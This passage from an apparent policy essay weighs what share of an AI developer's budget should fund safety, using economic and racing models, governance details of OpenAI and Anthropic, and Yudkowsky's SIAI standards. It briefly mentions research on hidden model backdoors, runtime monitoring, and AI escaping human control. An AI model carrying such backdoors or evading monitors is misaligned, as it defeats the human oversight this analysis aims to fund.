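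One problem with the comparison is that the nuclear figure is a share of capital costs, which are what a company pays to build a plant. Much of the safety part buys things that engineers already understand, such as containment buildings and backup cooling, whereas an AI developer's safety budget has to pay for discovering what works. The nuclear share also results largely from safety requirements. Regulators require protection against particular accidents, and a reactor design that provides it more cheaply can have a lower safety share without being more dangerous. An AI company that adopted only the 25% figure would spend the same share on safety without having to meet a comparable standard.

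An alternative to requiring a share of spending is to cap risk, as aviation regulation does. The AI Futures Project cites the US aviation regulator's ceiling of a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition. For AI, it gives an example ceiling of 1% existential risk per company per month. That is about 14,000 times as high per hour, for a far worse event, but the group thinks companies might find even 1% extremely hard to achieve.

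Calculating a safety share for drug development would require splitting the cost of some trials, because the same trial can test both whether a drug works and whether it harms patients. Bengio and colleagues cite medicines, finance and nuclear energy as evidence that society can govern risky technologies, but they do not take a percentage from these fields.

The main proposals use several bases, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

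| Proposer | Date | Share | Base | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023 | 20% for safety | Compute secured by then | Research on controlling superintelligent AI |
| Bengio and colleagues | October 2023, May 2024 | At least one third for safety and ethical use | AI R&D budget | High stakes and neglected research |
| International Dialogue on AI Safety | October 2023 | At least one third for safety | AI R&D spending | Need for major research progress |
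| Hinton | June 2024 | 20–30% for research on loss of control | Company's compute | Uncertainty about AI smarter than humans |
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | 25% for published safety research | All compute | Slower capability research, more safety work |
| Dean and Larsen | November 2026 | At most 15% for capability work | All compute | About a year's delay |
| ptd | November 2026 | 25% for safety, rising later | Compute, once AI reaches 205 ECI points | Safety costs of nuclear plants |

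Even the two demands for 25% of compute can differ greatly in practice. At the developer that spends 73% of its compute budget on uses other than serving paying customers, 25% for safety would be about a third of the compute left after serving customers. Under the AI Futures Project's rule for customers, 25% would be five sixths of what is left.

### Could safety research use that much?

A company that raised safety spending from 6% to a third of its budget in one year might run out of good projects, because it can't hire experienced researchers as fast as it can move money. The extra money could go to weak studies or to expensive experiments that produce little useful knowledge.

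Safety researchers have many problems to work on. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues listed projects such as building tests that expose AI systems to rare disasters, finding hidden "backdoors" that make a model misbehave on a secret signal, and training models to report their uncertainty. Some safety work also needs a lot of compute but relatively few people. The AI Futures Project gives the example of monitoring AI systems while they run. These examples weaken the objection more for compute than for money, since a third of a large budget would still have to pay for many skilled researchers.

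Phasing in the share is better than insisting on a third at once. The AI Futures Project would start its safety minimum at about 5% and raise it to perhaps 25% if the arrangement produced safety progress without too much capability progress. However, later funding can't make up for the time lost to a slow start. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that safety methods need years of scrutiny, and recall that a published proof of the four-colour theorem, a famous problem about colouring maps, stood for years before anyone found the flaw.

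A fixed share also ties safety spending to the size of the capability budget. If a company doubles its R&D budget to train a larger model, a one-third rule doubles the safety budget too, whether or not there are twice as many useful safety projects. Bengio and colleagues partly defend this link by warning that more capable systems can better exploit weaknesses in oversight and may fail in ways that researchers have so far seen only in theory. Safety needs may well grow with capability, but not necessarily at the same rate as the budget.

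### How companies could stretch the label

A higher required share makes it more tempting for companies to relabel existing work as safety. If the company with a $10 billion R&D budget reports $3.3 billion of safety work but would have done 70% of it anyway, the one-third rule has added about $1 billion of safety work. A 10% rule that counted only additional work would have added the same amount.

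Much research also serves both safety and capabilities. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it safer and easier to sell. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture, and doubts that a regulator could separate the parts, because the company would know far more about the work. It proposes requiring companies to publish the research they do with their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would bear the full cost and have to share the results with its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat.

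Publication could make the safety research less useful, though. To study its most advanced model, a company may need code it doesn't want competitors to see, so it might run the experiments on an older system instead. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow exceptions for sensitive details, such as a model's architecture, and have auditors check that companies still publish any capability gains. Even so, its forecast assumes that the 25% for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent directly on capability research, doubling the effective capability allocation from 5% to 10%.

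Under Dean and Larsen's proposed cap, an auditor has to decide only whether work advances capabilities, not what counts as safety. A company would therefore gain nothing by calling its moderators safety staff. But it could meet the cap by giving all the freed compute to customers, without funding any more safety research.

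## Can the right share be calculated?

The call for a third of research budgets to go to safety came without a calculation. To make one, a planner needs to know how likely a disaster is if nobody works on safety, how fast spending lowers that probability, how much damage a disaster would do, and what the project gives up by making slower progress. All four are hard to estimate. Published calculations start from risks as low as 1% and as high as 75%. A company that makes slower progress loses sales and perhaps its lead, and patients wait longer for new medicines. Planners know least about how fast safety spending lowers the risk, and the best share depends heavily on that rate.

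### A worked example

A simple model shows how the four quantities combine. It is only an illustration, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A project has a budget B and spends a share s of it on safety. If it spent nothing on safety, its work would be worth V, and each percentage point of the budget that goes to safety instead lowers that value by 1% of V. Without safety work, a disaster has probability r, and it would cost L. The constant k measures how effective each unit of safety spending is. The project's expected value is

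(1 − s)V − r × exp(−ksB) × L

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

This formula assumes diminishing returns. If kB is 10, moving the first 10% of the budget to safety cuts the risk by 63%. The next 10% cuts the remaining risk by 63%, a much smaller absolute reduction.

Raising s slightly costs the project V per unit of share and saves kB × r × exp(−ksB) × L. The saving shrinks as s grows, so the best share, s*, is the point where the saving has fallen to equal the cost:

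kB × r × exp(−ks*B) × L = V

s* = ln(kB × r × L/V) ÷ kB

Suppose that kB is 10, that the risk without safety work is 10%, and that a disaster would cost 100 times V. The best share is then ln(100) ÷ 10, or about 46%, and it lowers the risk from 10% to 0.1%.

The best share changes fairly slowly with r and L because they are inside a logarithm. If a disaster were ten times as bad, the best share would rise to 69%. This project loses about twice as much from spending 10 percentage points too little on safety as from spending 10 points too much, so a planner who is unsure of the numbers should lean towards more safety.

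The same formula shows why a company might choose a far smaller share than the public would want. If the company counts only a tenth of the loss, because the rest falls on outsiders, its best share drops from 46% to 23%, and if it counts only a hundredth, its best share is zero.

Doubling the budget while everything else stays the same lowers the best share to about 26%, though safety spending still rises by 15%. The share falls because, in this model, a given amount of protection costs a larger project no more than a smaller one, so it takes a smaller fraction of the larger budget. But a larger budget may also produce a more dangerous system. If the risk without safety work rises from 10% to 40%, the larger project's best share is about 33%, and it spends 45% more on safety than the smaller project did.

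These figures assume that V stays the same when the budget doubles. If V also doubles, while L and the 10% risk don't change, the best share falls to 23% and absolute safety spending doesn't rise. Budgets alone therefore don't determine whether a richer project should spend a smaller share.

The effectiveness of safety work has a less obvious effect. The table changes only kB, keeping the original 10% risk and a loss of 100 times V.

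| Effectiveness (kB) | Best safety share | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | 100% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 78% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 46% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 7% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.001% |

When safety work is nearly useless, spending the entire budget on it would lower the risk only from 10% to 9.5%. That would reduce expected losses by about half of V but give up all of V. When safety work is very effective, a small share removes nearly all the risk. The best share is highest when effectiveness is between these extremes, so a low share can be right either because safety work barely reduces the risk or because a small amount is enough.

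In the hopeless case, though, the project shouldn't go ahead, because its expected value is about −9V even at the best share. The formula only finds the best way to divide a budget that someone has already decided to spend. In this example, the project is worth doing only if kB is above about 4.9. A best share of 100% also amounts to cancelling the project, and the model is crude at that point because it still includes a 3.7% risk from a project that builds nothing.

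### How fast do returns diminish?

Companies face a similar problem when they decide how much to spend on protecting their data. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the standard economic model for this decision in 2002. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2016) explains that a company calculates its expected loss by multiplying the probability of a breach by the loss it would cause, then adds protection until another dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by only a dollar. For two broad families of curves describing the returns on this spending, the best amount is never more than about 37% of the expected loss.

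That limit is of little use for AI. It is a fraction of the expected loss, not of a budget. In the worked example, the expected loss without safety work is ten times V, so the limit would allow spending of up to 3.7 times V, far more than the project is worth.

The calculated share also depends on the choice of curve. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs a curve that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions, yet the best spending approaches 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing a technical condition about the curve's smoothness can raise the figure close to 100%. Willemson also saw no reason to assume that the original curves match any real security problem.

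The best share depends on the shape of the curve, even if everyone agrees on what the first safety spending achieves. In the worked example, a 7% share halves the risk. Another curve from Gordon and Loeb's families, r ÷ (1 + 14.4s), also halves the risk at 7%, but then flattens sooner. The best share under that curve is 76% instead of 46%, because more risk is left to remove. An experiment that measured only the effect of the first 7% could not show which share was best.

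Gan models a single AI developer using a curve with slower returns. Half of safety learning depends on dedicated compute, and that half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up overall learning by only about a fifth. In the main scenario, a developer that gives 5% of its compute to safety faces a 75% probability of catastrophe. Raising the share to 15% by taking compute from customers lowers the probability to 58%. Gan's figures imply that a 31% share would lower it to 41%, and a 46% share to 31%. The last 15 percentage points of compute therefore reduce the probability by only 10 points, compared with 17 points for the first 10 added.

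In this model, the best share for safety changes as capabilities grow, so any single percentage is an approximation. For the same loss to customers as a constant 15%, a developer could give safety 26% of its compute over the first 30% of the capability range, then return to 5%. This would lower the probability of catastrophe from 58% to 52%. A larger early share works better because early safety knowledge protects against all the later danger, and because customers lose less while compute is scarce and models are weaker.

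Gan also accounts for the effects of slower progress. A developer can take compute for safety from capability research instead of from customers, which delays its most advanced system but gives safety research more time. Under the main assumptions, taking the compute from customers removes more risk for each unit of service they lose. The opposite is true if capability research already uses more than 64% of compute, because taking a little from such a large share causes less delay. The result also depends on how much customers value additional service, which Gan assumes rather than measures.

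### What should a whole society spend?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this kind of calculation to a whole economy. In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk that AI kills everyone. Spending lowers the risk exponentially, as in the worked example, but some of the risk remains however much people spend. Jones takes the development of AI as given, so safety spending reduces consumption but never delays AI.

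| Input | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% |
| Part of the risk that spending can remove | Half |
| Effect of spending one full year's GDP | Removes half of the removable part |
| Value of a person's remaining life | $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption |
| Time until the risk arrives | 10 years |
| Weight on future generations | None |

With these inputs, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The share is large mainly because of the high value placed on each life. American agencies use about $10 million per life when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per capita. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

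Halving the starting risk lowers the best share to 8.3% of GDP, and doubling it raises the share to 23.2%. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the share is 5.9%. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present population, it is 29.5%. As in the worked example, the best share falls if spending is either less or more effective. It is 7.2% if spending a year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable risk, and 12.5% if it would remove 80%.

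Jones also derives a condition under which the best amount to spend is zero. It holds, approximately, when the product of three numbers is below 1: the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and the amount people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

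To allow for uncertainty, Jones drew the inputs at random 10 million times, with starting risks between 0% and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33% of the draws. When the starting risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the best share was zero in 13% of draws. Each draw gives the best share for a society that knows its own inputs, but a real government has to choose one amount without knowing them, so these averages are not quite recommendations.

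Jones's more cautious conclusion is that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of the cases he considers. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts this at more than $310 billion a year in the United States. Jones told Gilson that he could not give an exact figure, but that the right one was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

These results don't tell us what share any one company should spend on safety, because a society's spending could also include government laboratories, defences against engineered viruses, and safety research at universities. A company's best share would depend on what its own spending achieves and on how much everyone else spends. If governments paid for most of the useful research, each company's best share might be lower.

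Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also consider a whole society. They compare a future with risky AI to one in which AI is certain to go well but people give up a fraction of consumption every year forever. Even with the AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low risk estimates, they find that a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would give up at least 10% of consumption for that certainty. They conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. However, their figure is the most that complete safety would be worth. Deciding how much to spend also requires knowing how much safety the money buys, which is the part of Jones's model with the least evidence behind it.

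### What do competing projects choose?

A planner can weigh the whole loss, but a project in a race also has to consider what happens if it comes second. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0.

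Hostility, written e, is how much a team minds losing. At e = 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of n equal teams lowers its safety level s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when

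s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 50%, and five teams choose 20%.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the case where each team knows only its own capability and the case where all capabilities are public. The table uses their formulas with μ = 1, which means that giving up all safety helps a team as much as moving from the lowest capability to the highest.

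| Hostility (e) | Teams | Disaster risk, no information | Disaster risk, own capability known | Disaster risk, all capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More hostility raises the risk in every case, and more teams usually do too. Information is harmful because a team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a close rival has reason to cut safety. But once teams know their own capabilities, publishing every team's capabilities can lower the risk if hostility is moderate, as in the table's last two rows.

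More teams can also reduce the risk when skill matters much more than risk-taking. When μ = 5, hostility is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The safety level in this model is a probability of success, not a share of the budget. To convert one to the other, a planner would again need the returns curve. The model is better evidence about whether competition raises or lowers safety than about how much any project should spend on it.

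In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that choose how to divide limited resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. As more companies enter, each puts a smaller share into safety. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). Giving every company more resources always speeds up the race, but when there are few companies it can still lower the risk, because they put enough of the extra resources into safety.

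*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates what happens if a regulator imposes a safety share on three racing companies but lets them choose how much compute to put into capability research. The last column shows the risk if a common rule also set the research share at the level that is best for the three companies together.

| Required safety share | Capability research share chosen in the race | Catastrophe risk in the race | Catastrophe risk with a common research rule |
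|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

A fivefold increase in the safety share removes 21 points of risk, much less than the common rule removes without any increase. This is partly because safety work makes speed less dangerous, so each company races faster. But at a 5% safety share, the common rule cuts capability research to almost nothing and lengthens development from 18 months to 69.

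Gan probably exaggerates how much companies would speed up. In the 25% case, the companies take every remaining chip from their customers. They lose nothing by doing this because Gan leaves customer revenue out of the companies' goals. A company that needed that revenue would have less compute to move into the race.

In this model, restraint by one company only partly reduces the risk. If one of the three cuts its capability research to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that a credible promise to go slower can lead rivals to slow down.

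The models reach different conclusions about openness because they consider different kinds of it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing more about rivals' strength leaves the contest in place and usually makes it more dangerous. In Gan's model, companies that immediately publish all their capability findings slow to the pace of the common rule. Sharing every finding ends the contest because nobody can get ahead.

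Better safety research may not end a race either. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that neither controls. If the companies are tied, they can both pause when their systems are slightly too advanced for the available safety knowledge, but they race once that gap is large. Even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as companies can develop AI, racing at full speed remains an equilibrium, so neither company would gain by slowing down alone.

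Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people respond to their rivals. In a simplified race game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after an opponent had just done so. Raising the players' own risk had a smaller, statistically unclear effect. Company boards may behave differently, but the result is a reason to doubt that companies would increase the share of resources they devote to safety just because the estimated risk had gone up.

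### Spillovers and safety that money can't buy

Most of these models treat safety and capability as separate purchases, though much research contributes to both. In the worked example, suppose half of every dollar spent on safety also counts as capability progress. Safety then costs half as much, and the best share rises from 46% to 53%. But the same progress may bring dangerous abilities sooner. If that cancels half of the protection from safety spending, the best share rises to 92%. If it cancels all of the protection, the best share is zero. A planner who can't measure this spillover therefore doesn't know whether to raise or lower the share.

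Some of the risk may also remain however much is spent, as Jones assumes. If spending can remove only half of the risk in the worked example, the best safety share falls only from 46% to 39%. But the remaining risk rises from 0.1% to just over 5%, and the project's expected value drops from 0.44V to about −4.5V, so the project should not go ahead even with a seemingly generous 39% share for safety.

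A project can pay researchers to look for dangerous flaws, but its managers must also be willing to delay the launch when the researchers find one. Safety also takes time. Gan finds that if nine tenths of safety learning needed no dedicated compute, extra safety compute would add so little knowledge that slowing capability research would be the cheaper way to reduce the risk, regardless of customer demand for the chips.

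## Should non-profits, companies and richer projects meet the same threshold?

In his 2001 standards, Yudkowsky asked SIAI, as a non-profit, to build in safety features earlier and more completely than a company. He thought a non-profit was freer to do so. Researchers in a company might have little control over what percentage of time or money goes to safety, and the company's customers might not want a "hyper-wary" product.

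A company shouldn't get a lower threshold because its researchers don't control the budget. If they don't, people who want more safety work should direct that demand to the executives and directors who do. Customers' tastes don't justify a lower threshold either. They affect how a product behaves, but much safety research doesn't change that behaviour. For example, a company could spend a third of its research budget on finding out how its models work without making its chatbot refuse more requests.

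Some safeguards get in customers' way. Anthropic has programmes that let verified users in biology and computer security past some of its restrictions. It admits in its October 2026 Public Benefit Report (quoted by Davis in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*) that the review can take days or weeks. This is a reason to design safeguards well, but it has little to do with how much a company should spend on safety.

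### Aim and closeness to danger

Yudkowsky also justified SIAI's strict standard by its goal of building an AI that would improve itself past the human level. He expected and hoped that the projects closest to a hard takeoff would be the ones trying for it, and that those projects would tend to take Friendliness more seriously. In 2001, when the alternative was a company selling data-mining software, whether a project was a non-profit or a company was a fair guide to how dangerous it might become.

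It is a poor guide now, because companies have adopted SIAI's aim. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the company is pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). Anthropic says in its prospectus that its business will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement (thezvi, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). By Yudkowsky's reasoning, the standard he wrote for SIAI should apply to both companies.

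He also considered a company that had followed the lighter standard and suddenly found itself in a hard takeoff. It would have "a lot of work to do" before it was even nominally ready. The AI might help, but a quick pause to catch up might be impossible, and the company might have to accept the social risks of a long one. The lighter standard is therefore safe only for a company far from a takeoff. If the difference depends on closeness to dangerous capability, the threshold should rise as a project gets closer, whatever its legal form.

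One objection is that a higher threshold for the leader could let a less careful project overtake it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after working there and at OpenAI, said that some developers carry on because they feel "locked in a race" with people they consider less responsible. The objection is serious if the rule applies only to the leader. If it covers every project above a given level of capability, the leader has to meet the higher threshold alone only until its rivals reach that level, which at present would usually take a few months.

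Yudkowsky opposed regulation in 2001, partly because he expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would be best able to handle Friendliness. Hibbard called this neglect of politics a fundamental error. He is supported by Coxon, who said that OpenAI and Anthropic cared more about beating competitors than about safety. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon, according to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, Davis reports. Even researchers who understand the danger may be unable to make their employer spend more on safety.

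### What legal form requires

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and in 2019 added a for-profit subsidiary under the non-profit's control. In October 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public mission as well as profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that on questions of safety and security these directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. This is a strong constraint on the directors' decisions, but it doesn't require the company to spend a minimum amount on safety.

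The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion, initially for curing diseases and protecting society against the risks of AI. This was about a fifth of the value of its shares at the time, roughly $130 billion. The pledge should not count toward OpenAI's safety share, because part of the money is for medicine and a grant from a shareholder does not change how the company divides its own research budget.

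Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from early on. This form lets its board pursue the company's mission of developing advanced AI responsibly and the interests of people the company affects, alongside stockholders' financial interests, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Such a board could defend spending either 30% or 3% on safety. Anthropic warns investors that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports. The warning makes it easier for directors to choose safety but doesn't oblige them to. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit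 Trust*.

Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake, which it describes as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. The trustees elect three of the seven directors. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold a majority of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. The founders could therefore block a seventh director who would side with the trustees against them. thezvi adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

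Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so public shareholders can't vote to make them spend less on safety. This weakens the old excuse that people inside a company can't set the safety share. The founders still need investors' money, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's duty to the public might lead some investors to discount the stock. Anthropic still held a record sale on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

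Anthropic gave no figure for safety spending in its draft prospectus. It called safety work "resource-intensive" and said that the returns were unclear and that it had to divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, by thezvi's account, but had also agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years. If it spread the payments evenly, its reserves would cover two to three years of them.

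The best public figure remains the 6% of research compute that went to safety in one week of July. It may be somewhat low, because Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. Anthropic also expects its published measurements to shift if leading developers agree to slow down together. If the safety share rose then, the reason would be less competition, since the company's legal form would not have changed.

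A company founded for safety alone raises a different problem. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with a safe superintelligence as its only goal and only planned product. The founders said they would keep short-term commercial pressure away from the work and advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. If all work towards a safe superintelligence counts as safety, the company's safety share is 100% and it passes every threshold, even when all its researchers are making models more capable. Outsiders can learn something about such a company from a threshold only if the threshold classifies each piece of work by what the work does.

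### The charge that Anthropic is unsafe

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement, whose central sentence is "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), the signatories accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, of undercutting its own safety pledges, and of lobbying for rules that served its interests. The National initially counted at least 80 prominent signatories, and the organisers later counted more than 1,000.

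The clearest evidence for the charge is that in February Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development on its own if its safety measures were inadequate. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the organisers also allege Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's executive director, argues that a company can't credibly call itself safe while it weakens earlier commitments. But Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that the statement concerns Anthropic's conduct and is not based on a technical test of its models.

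The signatories also disagree with one another about AI. They include the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, co-founders of the AI companies Hugging Face and xAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster. They can agree that Anthropic's image is misleading without agreeing on how much any company should spend on safety. The statement is good evidence that many informed people no longer treat a public benefit charter as proof of safety, but it gives no reason to think that Anthropic spends a smaller share on safety than its rivals.

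Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National, and no later reply to the statement is known. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered similar criticism from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin in October. Amodei cited examples such as Anthropic's support for California's AI safety law, its strict filters against biological misuse, its delay of a model called Mythos, and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agreed that Anthropic had made substantial sacrifices for these choices but still found its safety culture inadequate.

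Most of Amodei's examples are decisions that reduced Anthropic's sales or slowed it down, and these would count for little under a threshold based on spending. Dropping the promise to pause would not affect whether the company met the threshold. Two companies with a 20% safety share could behave very differently when a test shows that a profitable model is dangerous.

### When more money makes a project safer

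Yudkowsky thought public approval of AI might help non-profits catch up with companies, because donations depend more on public opinion than investment does. He considered this an advantage only to the extent that non-profits tend to be more aware of Friendliness or to spend more effort on it.

That condition still matters to donors. If a non-profit AI developer spends 6% of its budget on safety and spreads a $1 million gift the same way, the gift would buy $60,000 of safety work. The other $940,000 might speed up the AI race. The same gift to a group that works only on safety would buy $1 million of safety work, and neither amount depends on whether the recipient is a charity.

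A small non-profit may also do more good by helping rich projects than by competing with them. SIAI hoped to employ a "Friendship Evangelist", an expert who would advise other AI projects and who could sign the secrecy agreements that companies require because they would not be on SIAI's own development team. The idea is attractive because rich projects have so much more money. In 2011, SIAI's four listed full-time salaries and its fellowship programme cost about $406,000 a year, according to figures it gave the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011). Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026 was $35 billion, about 86,000 times as much.

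Money from companies can compromise the non-profits that advise or criticise them, though. The Center for AI Safety describes Anthropic's leaders as roughly the only funders of the AI safety field, and argues that researchers hold back criticism for fear of losing grants and jobs. The centre's statement shows that this pressure doesn't silence everyone. But Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so the share offering may make the field more dependent on them while giving it more to spend.

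Yudkowsky also claimed that differences in funding or talent would matter more than the speed lost to safety work. This followed from his forecast that Friendliness would add at most a tenth to the programmers' work. If so, a careful project with over 10% more programmers of equal ability would finish before a careless one.

The claim fails when the safety share is large. If safety work contributes nothing to capabilities, a project with a 6% safety share needs about 6% more total resources than a rival that ignores safety to do the same amount of capability work. With a share of one third, it needs 50% more. In the AI Futures Project's example, where safety gets 83% of research compute, it needs six times as much as the rival.

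It also fails when the leading projects are evenly matched. A company that could finish a model in 12 months would take 18 if it moved a third of its resources to safety and its speed fell in proportion. Leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the six-month delay would probably lose the company its lead. A lead may also grow once AI systems help build their successors. Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next.

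Yudkowsky made an exception for abundant computing power, which he expected would let less brilliant people build AI. If money then mattered much more than researchers' ability, humanity's safety would depend on how widely developers accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. Today's methods come close to his exception. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark calls the technology "more akin to something grown than something made" (quoted in Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

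Both of his claims about funding are reasons not to be lenient with rich companies. If funding largely decides who builds the most powerful AI first, the richest project's safety matters most. If the leaders have similar funding, safety work can make one of them lose the race, so they need a common threshold more than they need generous donors.

### A percentage or a sum of money?

Suppose a non-profit with a $10 million budget spends 30% of it on safety, and a company with a $10 billion budget spends 3%.

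| | Non-profit | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | $3 million | $300 million |
| Other spending | $7 million | $9.7 billion |
| Safety spending per dollar of other spending | 43 cents | 3 cents |

The company spends 100 times as much on safety. If both publish what they learn, the world will probably learn more from the company, because it can run experiments that the non-profit couldn't afford even with its entire budget. If training a large model to test a new safety method costs $50 million, for example, the company can do it six times. Anthropic has long argued similarly that leading on safety requires building advanced models, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023.

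The company spends a hundred times as much as the non-profit, but it would not necessarily learn a hundred times as much. If results grew with the square root of spending, it would learn ten times as much. It might also keep its best findings secret, or spend most of its $300 million on problems specific to its own products.

The company looks worse when the two are judged by whether each project's own system is safe. With $7 million for everything else, the non-profit probably can't build a system anywhere near the frontier, and $3 million may be more than enough to make its system safe. The company has $9.7 billion to make its models more powerful and release them to customers. The $300 million it spends on safety could be far too little, even though it equals the total budgets of 30 such non-profits.

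A fixed minimum of $300 million would close every small project, yet it would be only 0.3% of a company's budget if that budget grew to $100 billion. A fixed minimum would also reward mergers. Ten companies that each had to spend $100 million on safety could merge and have to spend only $100 million instead of $1 billion. A percentage avoids this, since the merged company would have to spend the same total as before.

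A percentage threshold scales with a project's resources, while a list of required tasks ensures that essential work gets done at projects of any size. A sensible rule would use both. It might require every developer of a powerful model to run certain dangerous-capability tests, whatever the cost, and the largest developers to also spend a share of their research budgets on unsolved safety problems.

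### Exemptions and rising thresholds

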